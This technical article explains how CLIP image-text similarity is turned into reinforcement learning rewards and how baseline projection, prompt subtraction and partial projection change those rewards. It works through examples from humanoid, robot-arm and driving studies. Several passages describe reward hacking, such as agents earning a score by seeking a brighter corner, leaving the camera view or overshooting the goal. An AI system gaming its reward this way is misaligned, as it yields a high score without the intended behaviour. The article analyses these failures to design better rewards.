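# Correcting image-text similarity rewards: baseline projection, the modality gap and prompt ensembles

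## How an image-text model scores an agent, and what can go wrong in the score

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, with rewards. At each step the agent acts, its surroundings change, and a reward function returns a number. Over many attempts the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, the hard part is writing the reward function. The height of a simulated robot's centre of mass works as a reward for standing up, but what to measure for kneeling or sitting in the lotus position is much less obvious.

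An alternative is to describe the goal in a sentence and have a pretrained image-text model rate how well a picture of the robot fits it. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) did this with a simulated humanoid and the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling". They used CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a kind of model that matches pictures with captions, without retraining it for the task. With a large enough CLIP model, the humanoid learned to kneel. But the rating also responds to things unrelated to kneeling, and an agent that maximises the rating will pursue those as well.

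### Contrastive training

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. Once every embedding is scaled to length one, the similarity of an image and a sentence is the dot product of their embeddings. This equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

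The encoders start out knowing nothing about which pictures belong with which words. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained them on 400 million images from the internet with the text that accompanied each. They worked through the collection in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within a batch every image meets every caption, which gives 32,768 true pairings and more than a billion false ones, and training adjusts both encoders so that the similarities of the true pairings rise and those of the false ones fall. For image i the quantity to minimise is

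L_i = −log [ exp(c_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(c_ij / τ) ]

where c_ij is the similarity of image i and caption j, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a temperature that sets how sharply the formula separates near-equal similarities. A mirror-image loss asks each caption to pick out its own image.

This loss depends only on the differences between similarities in the batch. Adding 0.1 to every similarity leaves the loss unchanged, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. A similarity of 0.25 is therefore neither good nor bad on its own.

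The comparisons in training are also mostly easy. A caption about a kneeling robot competes in its batch with web captions about all sorts of other things, whereas an agent learning to kneel needs a ranking of frames that show the same robot on the same floor and differ only in how far its knees are bent. Rocamonde and colleagues seem to have run into this limit. Their humanoid reached a 100% success rate on five of eight tasks, but only 64% on "hands on hips" and 0% on "arms crossed". They conjecture that CLIP cannot tell these poses from plain standing.

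### The raw similarity reward

Turning CLIP into a reward function takes very little machinery. The text encoder processes the goal prompt, "a humanoid robot kneeling", once, which gives the embedding g. At each step the simulator renders a frame, and the image encoder turns the frame into an embedding s. The reward for that step is

r = s · g

with no further processing. This is the raw similarity reward. A standard learning algorithm then uses it exactly as it would use a hand-written one. In the humanoid experiments Rocamonde and colleagues trained for 10 million steps, in episodes of 100 steps each. One of the authors watched the resulting behaviour and counted an episode as a success if the robot knelt for at least half of it. With the largest of four CLIP models every episode passed, and with each of the three smaller models none did.

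The formula is still in use. *MARVL* (2026), on robotic manipulation, and *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), on autonomous driving, both give it as the common definition of a reward from an image-text model. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) uses it with an original OpenAI CLIP model as a baseline for a newer method.

Radford and colleagues use CLIP to classify a photograph by comparing it with many captions and choosing the best match. Anything that raises the image's similarity to all the captions equally, such as sharpness, doesn't affect the choice. An agent's reward instead compares many images with a single caption, so any such feature can make one frame score higher than its neighbour, even if the frame fits the caption no better.

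### Spurious directions

If two frames with embeddings s and s′ show the same progress on the task, their rewards differ by (s′ − s) · g. When this difference is not zero, s′ − s points along a spurious direction, which is a direction in embedding space along which the reward changes although progress on the task does not. Similarly, if two sentences with embeddings g and g′ describe the same goal, the rewards they give the same frame differ by s · (g′ − g), and g′ − g also points along a spurious direction when this difference is not zero.

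Lighting is a simple example. If the humanoid holds one kneeling pose under a bright lamp and then under a dim one, the embedding changes because the image encoder responds to brightness. If the web pictures captioned as robots tended to be brightly lit, g would point partly towards brightness and the bright frame would score higher. The harm depends on whether the agent can affect the lighting in its frames. Flicker that it cannot influence only adds noise to the reward. But if one corner of the simulated room is brighter than the rest, the agent can earn reward by moving there, and a sufficiently thorough learning algorithm will discover this.

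The kneeling experiments did not vary the lighting alone, but Rocamonde and colleagues did test other changes to the render. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the kneeling task succeeded in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and adding a better camera position raised it to 100%. The goal and the prompt stayed the same throughout, so the appearance of the scene clearly affects the score. The test does not isolate a spurious direction, though, because better textures may simply have made the pose easier for CLIP to recognise. *MARVL* plots the embeddings of frames from five robot-arm tasks, each seen from three viewpoints, and the frames cluster by viewpoint rather than by task. The camera therefore strongly influences s. Whether it influences the reward as strongly depends on how much of the resulting change in s lies along g, which cannot be determined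 from a plot of image embeddings alone.

The wording of the prompt is the other example. "A humanoid robot kneeling" and "a photo of a humanoid robot kneeling" state the same goal but have different embeddings. The agent cannot rewrite its prompt, but the wording affects which features of the image earn reward. If "a photo of" moves g towards photographic realism, frames that look more like photographs earn more reward. Radford and colleagues found that setting a class name inside "A photo of a …" raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by 1.3% over the bare name. They point out that training captions are usually whole sentences, and that a bare word such as "boxer" may mean a dog or an athlete. The gain in accuracy is only indirect evidence about rewards, but it shows that a few words that add little meaning can move a text embedding far enough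 to change how CLIP classifies an image.

In *VLM-RM*, a plain-language account of the humanoid project, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) report that early runs with smaller CLIP models produced some behaviour that looked like reward hacking, meaning a high score without the intended behaviour. This went away with larger models. They were surprised to find so little reward hacking, and they treat robustness against a stronger optimiser as an open question.

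### Which changes to a reward matter

Not every distortion of the score is harmful. The agent maximises its return, the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Suppose every episode lasts T steps, and replace the reward r by a·r + c, with a positive. The return G becomes

a·G + c·(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)).

The second term is the same for every policy, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change how the policies rank, so neither a constant offset nor a positive rescaling changes which policy is best.

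That result concerns the best policy, and learning algorithms do not always find it. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) added constants between −8 and 8 to every reward in a queue-management problem without a fixed end. The ordering of the policies stayed the same, but Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned at markedly different rates. The offset inflates every estimate of future reward, and errors in learning this large shared component can hide the small differences that should guide the choice of action. For the humanoid, with γ = 0.95 and 100 steps, a similarity of around 0.25 would contribute about 5 to the return under any policy, while the similarity might differ between frames by a few hundredths.

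Rescaling the reward can still change what an agent learns. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm used for the humanoid runs, maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy random. If the weight of that bonus is fixed, halving the reward has the same effect on the policy as doubling the bonus, and the agent behaves more randomly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which transformations of a reward leave which kinds of policy unchanged, and lists rescaling as harmless for optimal policies but not for policies of this type. Rocamonde and colleagues fixed the weight at 0.1 in one of their simpler tasks, so a correction that shrinks the spread of the reward could change the outcome there through rescaling alone.

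A non-linear transformation is more dangerous, even one that always increases and so preserves the ranking of single frames. A return is a sum of rewards, so it depends on the distances between them as well as their order. Suppose a steady crouch scores 0.25 on each of two steps, while a lunge scores 0.20 and then 0.29. The crouch has the higher return, 0.50 to 0.49. If we replace each similarity r with exp(100·r), the quantity inside CLIP's matching formula at the sharpest temperature its training allowed, every frame keeps its rank, but the lunge's total becomes about 27 times the crouch's. Skalse and colleagues show that where outcomes are partly random, even a complete ranking of whole trajectories is not enough to determine the best policy.

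Practitioners apply such transformations. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) compares the similarity for the current goal with the similarities for other goals, turns the result into a probability, and gives a reward of 1 if the probability exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. This restores the cancellation that makes classification work, but it treats a near miss like a complete failure. Clipping, which limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1, also loses distinctions. In a bowling example from *Observe and Look Further* (2018), a policy that knocks over one pin in a single throw gets the same clipped reward as one that knocks over all ten.

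A spurious direction has a different effect, adding an amount that varies from frame to frame. Some such additions are harmless. Suppose each state is assigned a number, called its potential. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding γ times the next state's potential minus the present state's potential to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this works. The additions cancel along the way, so no policy can gain by going round in circles. The reward from a bright corner does not cancel, because the robot receives it again at every step it stays there.

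### When episodes can end early

A constant offset is harmless when all episodes have the same length. But if the agent's actions can end an episode, the total contribution of an offset of c per step depends on how long the episode lasts, so a positive offset rewards delay and a negative one rewards ending early. The theorem about potentials does not cover this case. A constant offset corresponds to giving all states the same potential, but Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero wherever an episode terminates, which a nonzero constant cannot satisfy.

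In the CartPole benchmark, a cart has to balance a pole, and the standard episode ends when the pole falls. An agent that receives any positive reward per step, even the same number for every frame, will learn to keep the pole up because a longer episode earns more reward. A CLIP reward that carried no information would therefore appear to have solved the task. To prevent this, Rocamonde and colleagues removed early termination and ran episodes of a fixed 200 steps, so that the agent could learn only from differences in reward between frames.

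In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated hopping robot on a reward from an untrained network that gave the same output in every situation. The robot still reached about a third of an expert's score, because the task rewards staying upright. The bias can also work against the task. When the goal was for a robot arm to reach a block as quickly as possible, a strictly positive reward with no special treatment of final states failed completely, even with 600 expert demonstrations. Naik and colleagues describe a maze with a reward of −1 per step until the exit. Adding 1 to every reward makes them all zero, so the agent no longer has any reason to leave.

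Three corrections try to remove spurious directions from the raw similarity reward by changing the embeddings while CLIP stays frozen. Baseline projection adds a second sentence, such as "a humanoid robot", and scores a frame by its position along the line between the embeddings of the goal sentence and the added one. Another correction addresses the modality gap, which is the separation between the regions that image and text embeddings occupy. A prompt ensemble replaces g with the average embedding of several wordings of the same goal. All three are operations on vectors, so they can be compared by the direction each one removes.

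## Projecting onto the goal-minus-baseline direction

Baseline projection depends on a baseline prompt, an added sentence that describes the setting without the goal. If the baseline is "a humanoid robot" and the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling", the direction from the baseline embedding b to the goal embedding g should represent kneeling and little else. Rocamonde and colleagues, who proposed the method, call it goal-baseline regularization.

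### The definition in two forms

The embeddings s, g and b all have length one. Let proj(s) be the point nearest to s on the straight line through the points b and g. The reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖²

where α, the projection strength, runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the projection drops out. Since s and g have length one, ‖s − g‖² equals 2 − 2 s·g, and R is simply s·g, the raw similarity reward. At α = 1 only the nearest point on the line counts, and the reward is one minus half its squared distance from g. Values in between blend the two.

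Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026), in *RMTL*, use the same reward to teach a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube, but they write it with a matrix:

R = 1 − ½ ‖P(s − g)‖², where P = α·ddᵀ/‖d‖² + (1 − α)·I

Here d = g − b, the matrix ddᵀ/‖d‖² keeps only the part of a vector along d, and the identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged.

The two forms agree because g lies on the line. The vector inside the first formula equals α(proj(s) − g) + (1 − α)(s − g). Since proj(s) and g are both on the line, proj(s) − g is the part of s − g that runs along d, which is ddᵀ(s − g)/‖d‖². Substituting this gives P(s − g). P leaves the part of s − g along d unchanged and multiplies the perpendicular part by 1 − α. Ateş and colleagues set α to 0.9, which shrinks the perpendicular part to a tenth of its length.

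### What full projection removes

At α = 1 the perpendicular part disappears altogether. To see what the reward loses with it, split the raw similarity in two:

s·g = ½ s·(g + b) + ½ s·(g − b)

The shared direction, g + b, represents what the two prompts have in common. It is perpendicular to g − b, because (g + b)·(g − b) = g·g − b·b = 1 − 1 = 0. Full projection therefore keeps the component along g − b and discards the component along g + b.

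Full projection also discards every direction perpendicular to both prompts, which is nearly all of them in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions. Removing these directions doesn't change the raw reward s·g, because a component of the image embedding s perpendicular to the goal embedding g contributes nothing to it. Only one of the directions that full projection removes had any influence on the raw reward.

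Rocamonde and colleagues say that the direction from b to g captures the change from the default state to the target, and that projecting onto it removes irrelevant parts of the CLIP representation. This correctly describes what happens to the embedding, but it also implies that the reward might improve because projection broadly filters out irrelevant features, which the algebra doesn't support. They also caution that the direction may not capture everything relevant, so they treat α as a tunable parameter.

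Suppose brightening the lamp from the previous section raises the similarity to "a humanoid robot kneeling" by 0.02. If it also raises the similarity to the baseline, "a humanoid robot", by 0.02, the change lies entirely in the shared part and full projection cancels it. If it raises the baseline similarity by only 0.005, a difference of 0.015 remains. If it has no effect on the goal similarity but raises the baseline similarity by 0.02, the lamp doesn't affect the raw reward but lowers the projected reward, so the robot earns more in dimmer light. The baseline prompt adds its own spurious directions, and the correction helps only to the extent that the two prompts share theirs.

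The shared direction can also contain useful information. If the humanoid crawls out of the camera's view, the image's similarity to both prompts should fall, lowering the raw reward. A reward based only on the difference between the prompts may barely change.

### A worked example and the turning point

Write Δ for the similarity difference s·g − s·b, which is the same thing as s·d. The squared length of d is 2(1 − g·b). Working out the projection with these two facts gives the full-projection reward in closed form:

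R = 1 − (1 − g·b − Δ)² / (4(1 − g·b))

The image enters this formula only through Δ. Two frames with the same difference earn the same reward, whatever their separate similarities.

Now assume two prompts with g·b = 0.90 and two images. Image A shows the robot kneeling in a plain render, with similarity 0.27 to the goal prompt and 0.24 to the baseline prompt. Image B shows it standing but looks more like a photograph, with similarity 0.28 to both prompts. Raw similarity to the goal prompt therefore ranks B above A. The shared part of that score contributes 0.255 to A and 0.280 to B, while the difference part contributes 0.015 to A and nothing to B. B ranks higher because the 0.025 it gains from its photographic look exceeds the 0.015 that A gains from the kneeling.

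Under full projection, A has Δ = 0.03 and a reward of 1 − 0.07²/0.4, or about 0.988. B has Δ = 0 and a reward of 1 − 0.1²/0.4 = 0.975, so A now correctly ranks above B. A's nearest point on the line through b and g is 65% of the way from b to g, while B's is halfway.

The reward rises with Δ until it peaks at 1, when Δ = 1 − g·b and the nearest point on the line is g. Beyond that it falls, because the formula measures distance from g and an image's nearest point can lie past g. With g·b = 0.90, the peak is at Δ = 0.10, well above image A's 0.03.

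Nearly identical prompts make the turning point much lower. At g·b = 0.99 it is 0.01. An image with Δ = 0 then gets a reward of 0.9975, the same as an image with Δ = 0.02, and one with Δ = 0.03 gets 0.990. An agent trained on this reward would do best to kneel only slightly. Moving the prompts together also shrinks Δ, but more slowly than it lowers the turning point. The turning point is half the squared length of d, while Δ, for an image at a fixed angle to d, is proportional to the length. Halving the distance between the prompts therefore halves the typical Δ and quarters the turning point.

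How likely overshooting is in practice depends on how large the differences get, and they can exceed a few hundredths. For a simulated side collision, *VLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that half the difference between the image's similarities to a "clear road" prompt and a "collision" prompt was −0.14 with the largest CLIP model tested, so Δ was −0.28. This image leaned away from the goal, where there is no turning point, but one that leaned equally far towards its goal would overshoot with any pair of prompts whose g·b exceeded 0.72.

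Expanding the square gives another useful form:

R = [1 − (1 − g·b)/4] + ½Δ − Δ²/(4(1 − g·b))

The bracketed term is a constant, 0.975 in the example. Full projection therefore replaces the shared part of the score with a much larger fixed offset. In the humanoid runs, this offset would add about 19 to every return, nearly four times what a raw similarity of 0.25 adds. Where the agent can end an episode early, the offset gives it a strong incentive to continue.

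The offset also depends on the prompts, so it can change when the prompts change during an episode. Ateş and colleagues divide the pick-up task into approaching, aligning and grasping, and give each stage its own goal prompt against a common baseline. If one stage had g·b = 0.90 and the next 0.80, then under full projection the offset would fall from 0.975 to 0.950 at the switch, about twice the gap between images A and B. An agent that could influence the switch would have a reason to stay longer in the earlier stage.

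### Subtraction and softmax

If only the difference matters, one could subtract the similarities instead of projecting, as Huang and colleagues do. Their reward for a simulated car is half the similarity to "the road is clear with no car accidents" minus half the similarity to "two cars have collided with each other on the road". This is ½Δ, the middle term of the expansion above, so near Δ = 0 the two methods have the same slope and differ by a constant. Further from zero, the squared term bends the projected reward downwards, more strongly when the prompts are closer together.

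A softmax over the two prompts turns the same difference into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ))

where τ is the temperature. This always rises with Δ, as subtraction does. Below the turning point all three methods rank single frames identically. The sizes of the rewards are another matter:

| Similarity difference Δ | Subtraction, ½Δ | Full projection, g·b = 0.90 | Softmax, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
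| −0.03 | −0.015 | 0.958 | 0.047 |
| 0 (image B) | 0 | 0.975 | 0.500 |
| 0.03 (image A) | 0.015 | 0.988 | 0.953 |
| 0.06 | 0.030 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

As with the crouch and the lunge, the shape of the reward curve affects which behaviour earns more. A pose that holds Δ at 0.03 for two steps and one that goes from 0 to 0.06 both total 0.03 under subtraction. Full projection slightly favours the steady pose, 1.976 to 1.971, and the softmax favours it heavily, 1.905 to 1.498. Below zero, the softmax curve bends upwards. Two steps at −0.03 total 0.095, while −0.06 followed by 0 totals about 0.50, so an agent still far from the goal gains more from one good frame than from two mediocre ones. Projection's curve bends downwards everywhere, so it favours the steady pose below zero too.

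Practical versions of both methods flatten the curve further. Huang and colleagues clip ½Δ to between −0.03 and 0, then rescale the result to between 0 and 1. The car's target speed is this number times its maximum speed. A frame that resembles the clear road at least as much as the collision therefore gives a target of full speed, and a frame at −0.14 scores the same as one at −0.03. One advantage of clipping over projection is that a very good frame scores the same as a good one, not lower.

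*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* uses a softmax with several rival prompts, drawn at random from the list of tasks the agent can perform in that environment. They stay fixed throughout training so that the same frame always earns the same reward. On an emulated Android phone, the rivals of "open Gmail" are other apps to open. The probability is now

p = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−Δ_i/τ))

with one difference Δ_i for each rival. What all the prompts share, such as the look of a phone screen, still cancels, but the ranking no longer follows a single difference direction. At a low temperature the rival closest to the image dominates the sum, so each frame in effect has as its baseline whichever wrong goal it most resembles.

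### Putting unequal weight on the two prompts

Subtraction also allows the designer to weight the prompts differently. If the goal similarity has weight w and the baseline similarity 1 − w, the shared and difference parts separate as follows:

w(s·g) − (1 − w)(s·b) = (w − ½) s·(g + b) + ½ s·(g − b)

The weight w changes only the coefficient of the shared part, not that of the difference part. At w = 1 the formula is the raw similarity reward, and at w = ½ the shared part vanishes. Below ½ the shared part's coefficient is negative, so the agent gets more reward when its image is less similar to what the prompts have in common.

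In *LORD*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024) use that far end, w = 0. They argue that "drive safely" is too vague for a pretrained model to match with a picture, whereas everyone can picture a collision. They reward the car with one minus the similarity to the undesired state. In a simulated highway, they compared "White car collides with a blue car" as a state to avoid with "White car drives safely" as a goal to approach. Each trained policy drove 17 test episodes per traffic setting. With rewards from still images, the collision prompt gave 17 successes in the training traffic and 11 in the densest traffic, compared with 12 and 5 for the safety prompt.

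Their comparison with a constant reward makes this result less impressive. A car that received the same fixed reward at every step it survived succeeded in 17 and 9 episodes, so in the densest traffic the collision prompt produced two more successes out of 17. One minus a similarity is a large positive number at every step, so much of the prompt's effect could come from rewarding the car for surviving. That probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because cars trained on the collision prompt also drove about 14% farther in the training traffic than those trained on the constant reward. But the experiment is weak evidence that an image-text model recognises collisions better than safety.

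Huang and colleagues compared the balanced version with each prompt alone in the CARLA driving simulator. Over three training runs and ten fixed test routes, the car completed 93% of its routes with both prompts, 75% with the positive prompt alone, and 77% with the negative prompt alone. The average speed at collision was 0.02 km/h with both prompts, 1.47 km/h with the positive prompt alone, and 0.94 km/h with the negative prompt alone. These results would be expected if the shared part of the score is mostly noise. However, the raw values of the single-prompt rewards fall outside the clipping range that suits a difference, so those rewards need their own ranges, and part of the gap could come from how well each range fitted. All versions also included terms for speed, lane position and heading.

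Huang and colleagues' recordings of single scenes are more informative. In a side collision, similarity to the positive, clear-road prompt hardly fell, while similarity to the collision prompt rose to a clear peak. The shared part rose as the difference fell, so the two changes cancelled in the positive similarity. Subtraction therefore exposed a crash that the positive prompt alone would have missed. When the car left the road, both similarities fell together and the difference stayed nearly flat. The positive prompt alone would have penalised this, but subtraction removed the penalty. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to prompts that mention collisions but not road edges.

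The off-road case also shows the limits of two formal claims made for contrasting prompts. Huang and colleagues offer a theorem that maximising their reward encourages the agent to raise the positive similarity and lower the negative one simultaneously, assuming the embeddings accurately capture the content of images and sentences. But the reward only encourages a larger difference between the two, so it still rises if the positive similarity falls by 0.01 and the negative by 0.03. *DriveVLM-RL*, a later system from the same group, states a lemma that two prompts discriminate strictly better than one, because two frames with equal positive similarity can still differ in the negative. That is true, but two frames can also differ in positive similarity and have the same difference, in which case only the single prompt distinguishes them. With one prompt or two, the reward reduces the image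 to a single number and misses some changes, and the choice of prompts determines which ones.

### Choosing the baseline prompt

Rocamonde and colleagues use a neutral description of the setting as the baseline. It is "a humanoid robot" for all eight of their humanoid tasks and "a car in the mountain" for a task where a car must climb a hill. They did no prompt engineering and kept the first wording they tried for each task. A neutral baseline should cancel whatever the model associates with the robot itself, but it leaves everything that only the goal prompt mentions. For example, the goal prompt for the splits is "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits". Only this prompt mentions gymnastics, so if CLIP associates the word with mats and sports halls, those associations stay in the difference direction. "A humanoid robot practicing gymnastics" would be a better baseline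 for that task because both prompts would then mention gymnastics.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to words that appear only in the baseline. Ateş and colleagues contrast the goal "a robot gripper pinching a red cube between two fingers" with the baseline "a robot gripper and a red cube on a table". The table appears only in the baseline, so a view that shows less of it may score higher for that reason alone. They average the reward over six fixed cameras, which limits what the arm could gain by blocking one.

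For an abstract goal, a neutral baseline may remove too little or too much. When Huang and colleagues applied baseline projection to driving for comparison, they used "a car" as the baseline and "a car is driving safely" as the goal. Removing the car leaves the idea of driving safely, and it is hard to say what that looks like in a single frame. This problem led them to describe an undesired outcome instead.

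An opposite as baseline keeps the setting the same and reverses the outcome. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this for robot manipulation, following an earlier method called ZeST. It pairs an instruction with its inverse, such as opening a microwave with closing it, and multiplies the difference of the two sentence embeddings by the change in the image since the start of the episode:

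r = (s − s₀)·(g − b)

where s₀ is the embedding of the first frame. Multiplied out, this is the current frame's Δ minus the first frame's Δ. The first frame is the same for every policy that starts there, so subtracting it shifts all rewards in the episode by one constant. It puts episodes with different starting views on a common footing, but it removes no further spurious direction.

When the baseline describes the opposite of the goal, a picture with no microwave resembles neither sentence and has a Δ near zero, which is higher than the Δ of a picture of a clearly closed microwave. An agent that starts in front of a closed door could therefore increase its reward by blocking the camera. Similar wording can also cause a problem for projection, though not for subtraction. "Open the microwave" and "close the microwave" differ by one word, and if the text encoder places them close together,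 projection reaches its turning point sooner than the difference in meaning would suggest.

A near-miss caption, used as the baseline, describes the failure one expects. The humanoid never learned to cross its arms when the goal prompt was "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed". Against the neutral baseline, the difference direction contains both the standing and the crossed arms, so a robot that merely stands can collect part of the reward. Projecting against that baseline did not fix the failure. With "a humanoid robot standing up" as the baseline, standing would cancel and only the arms would count. But a robot lying on its back with its arms crossed might then score as well as one on its feet, and early in training, when the robot can't yet stand, the reward would not encourage it to learn to. A sharper baseline also can't supply a distinction that the image encoder misses.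 If pictures of crossed and hanging arms have nearly the same embedding, they have nearly the same Δ against any caption.

*DriveVLM-RL* uses a second model to write the baseline prompt. When a detector finds a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal in the camera view, a larger vision-language model looks at the most recent frames and describes the danger, for example "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". CLIP then scores the frame by its similarity to the clear-road prompt minus its similarity to this description. This fits the baseline to each scene, so a hazard that nobody anticipated can still lower the reward. But the wording changes from one frame to the next. If the model describes the same pedestrian in two ways, with embeddings b and b′, the reward changes by ½ s·(b − b′) although nothing on the road has changed. A fixed prompt has the same quirks of wording in every frame, while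 the quirks of these descriptions vary within an episode and with what the car does.

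## How strongly to project: the partial-projection parameter

Full projection removes the shared part of the score, which the raw similarity reward leaves intact. A projection strength α between 0 and 1 keeps some of it, but less than the value of α suggests, because the amount depends on (1 − α)².

### A weighted average of two rewards

Split the vector s − g into u, the part along the line through b and g, and v, the part perpendicular to it. Projection leaves u unchanged and multiplies v by 1 − α. Since u and v are at right angles, their squared lengths add up, and the reward at strength α is

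R_α = 1 − ½‖u‖² − ½(1 − α)²‖v‖²

At α = 1 the last term vanishes, which gives the full-projection reward R₁ = 1 − ½‖u‖². At α = 0 the formula gives the raw reward R₀ = 1 − ½‖u‖² − ½‖v‖². The term ½‖v‖² is therefore R₁ − R₀, and substituting it back gives

R_α = (1 − α)² R₀ + [1 − (1 − α)²] R₁

Partial projection thus gives an exact weighted average of the two rewards for any image and any pair of prompts. We write k for (1 − α)², the weight on the raw reward. The table lists k and the rewards of the plain image A and the more photographic image B from the worked example for several strengths.

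| Projection strength α | Raw weight k | Reward of A (kneeling) | Reward of B (standing) | Lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2700 | 0.2800 | −0.0100 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.5284 | 0.5302 | −0.0018 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.7294 | 0.7248 | 0.0046 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.8729 | 0.8638 | 0.0091 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9806 | 0.9681 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9878 | 0.9750 | 0.0128 |

B's raw reward is 0.0100 higher than A's, but with full projection A's reward is 0.0128 higher than B's. The ranking flips where k, the weight on the raw reward, is 0.56, at an α of about 0.25. An α of 0.5 gives the raw reward only a quarter of the weight, and equal weights require an α of about 0.29. Ateş and colleagues chose an α of 0.9 for their robot arm, which gives the raw reward a weight of 0.01 and is equivalent to full projection for most purposes.

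Writing S for the shared part ½ s·(g + b) and D for the difference part ½ s·(g − b) makes the effect of α easier to see:

R_α = constant + k·S + D − (1 − k)·D²/(1 − g·b)

The coefficient of D is 1 for every α. Near D = 0, where the squared term is negligible, α only sets the weight of the shared part relative to the difference part. Subtracting (1 − k)/2 times the baseline similarity from (1 + k)/2 times the goal similarity would give nearly the same reward. For α = 0.4, the goal weight is 0.68 and the baseline weight is 0.32.

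Partial projection also shrinks the squared term that makes the reward fall past the goal. If the shared part stays fixed, the peak moves from a similarity difference of 1 − g·b to (1 − g·b)/(1 − k). For g·b = 0.90 and α = 0.4, it moves from 0.10 to about 0.16. With nearly identical prompts, at g·b = 0.99, it moves only from 0.010 to about 0.016, so partial projection doesn't fix a badly chosen pair. At α = 0.9, the peak hardly moves.

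Values of α are not comparable between methods, even when the methods use the same matrix. *MARVL* applies the matrix to the text embedding and then takes a cosine. Multiplying the matrix by g gives (1 − α/2)g − (α/2)b, and the dot product of this vector with an unprojected image embedding is (1 − α)S + D. The shared part therefore has weight 1 − α, compared with (1 − α)² in the distance-based reward. At α = 0.9, these weights are a tenth and a hundredth. *MARVL* also projects the images, along a separate direction that runs from a picture of the starting state to a picture of the goal, which makes its α even harder to compare.

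### The case for stopping short

Rocamonde and colleagues keep α adjustable in case the difference direction misses something relevant to the task. Full projection removes only the shared part's influence on the raw reward, so anything useful that a lower α recovers must come from the shared part.

The shared part may reflect whether the robot is in the picture at all. The humanoid experiments used a fixed camera because the simulator's original camera moves with the robot, which can make some tasks impossible to judge. With a fixed camera, the robot can in principle crawl out of view, which should lower the image's similarity to both the baseline prompt and the goal prompt. The baseline similarity may fall further, because "a humanoid robot" fully describes a standing robot, while "a humanoid robot kneeling" matches it only partly.

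In an untested thought experiment with invented numbers, a standing robot has similarity 0.26 to the goal and 0.27 to the baseline, while the empty floor has 0.18 and 0.16. With g·b = 0.90 again, full projection gives a reward of 0.970 for the standing robot and 0.984 for the empty floor, so the reward rises when the robot leaves the frame. The raw reward falls by 0.08. With partial projection, leaving raises the reward when α is above about 0.61 and lowers it when α is below that.

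Under full projection, kneeling in view, as in image A, would still earn slightly more than the empty floor (0.988 against 0.984), so a robot that already knew how to kneel would have no reason to leave the view. Early in training, though, crawling out of view might well be easier to learn than kneeling, and once the robot is out of view, its reward stops changing and can't guide it back.

In the two invented examples, ranking the kneeling robot above the photographic standing one requires an α above 0.25, and discouraging the robot from leaving requires an α below 0.61, so any value in between satisfies both. Such a range need not exist. If the photographic look raised the shared part by more, or if the empty floor matched the two prompts less badly, the lower limit could exceed the upper one, and no single α would work for both.

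Keeping some of the shared part also keeps its spurious directions. At α = 0.4, a rise of 0.025 in the shared part makes up for a loss of about 0.009 in the difference part. The agent can therefore still offset such a loss by finding a brighter corner or a more flattering angle, though less effectively than with no projection. In simulation, the robot's position is available, so the designer could penalise leaving the frame directly and then set α without having to guard against that case. This is harder on a physical robot, and it works only for problems that someone has anticipated.

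### The best weight on the shared part

If a person has labeled each frame in a collection as showing the goal state or not, those labels can be used to determine how much of the shared part to keep, if any. Rocamonde and colleagues judge a reward by its correlation ρ with such labels, which they report as an EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance. For rewards of this kind, the distance equals √((1 − ρ)/2), so a higher correlation means a smaller distance. Correlation ignores constant offsets and positive rescaling, neither of which changes the best policy when episodes have a fixed length.

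Their appendix shows that the correlation has a simple form when the label is either 1 or 0:

ρ = √(p(1 − p)) · m/σ

Here p is the fraction of frames that show the goal, the separation m is the average reward of goal frames minus the average reward of the others, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over all frames. A good reward has a large separation relative to σ.

Now treat the reward as linear, k·S + D, which is reasonable while the similarity difference is small compared with 1 − g·b. Let m_S and m_D be the separations of the shared and difference parts, and V_S and V_D their variances. If the two parts are uncorrelated across the frames, then

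ρ = √(p(1 − p)) · (k·m_S + m_D) / √(k²·V_S + V_D)

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives m_S·V_D = k·V_S·m_D, so the best weight is

k* = (m_S / V_S) / (m_D / V_D)

Each part's weight increases with how well it separates goal frames from the rest and decreases with how much it varies. The corresponding projection strength is α = 1 − √k*.

As an example, take a collection in which half the frames show the goal. The difference part separates them by 0.020 and has a standard deviation of 0.020. The shared part separates them by only 0.010 and has a standard deviation of 0.025. The best weight is then

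k* = (0.010/0.000625) / (0.020/0.0004) = 16/50 = 0.32

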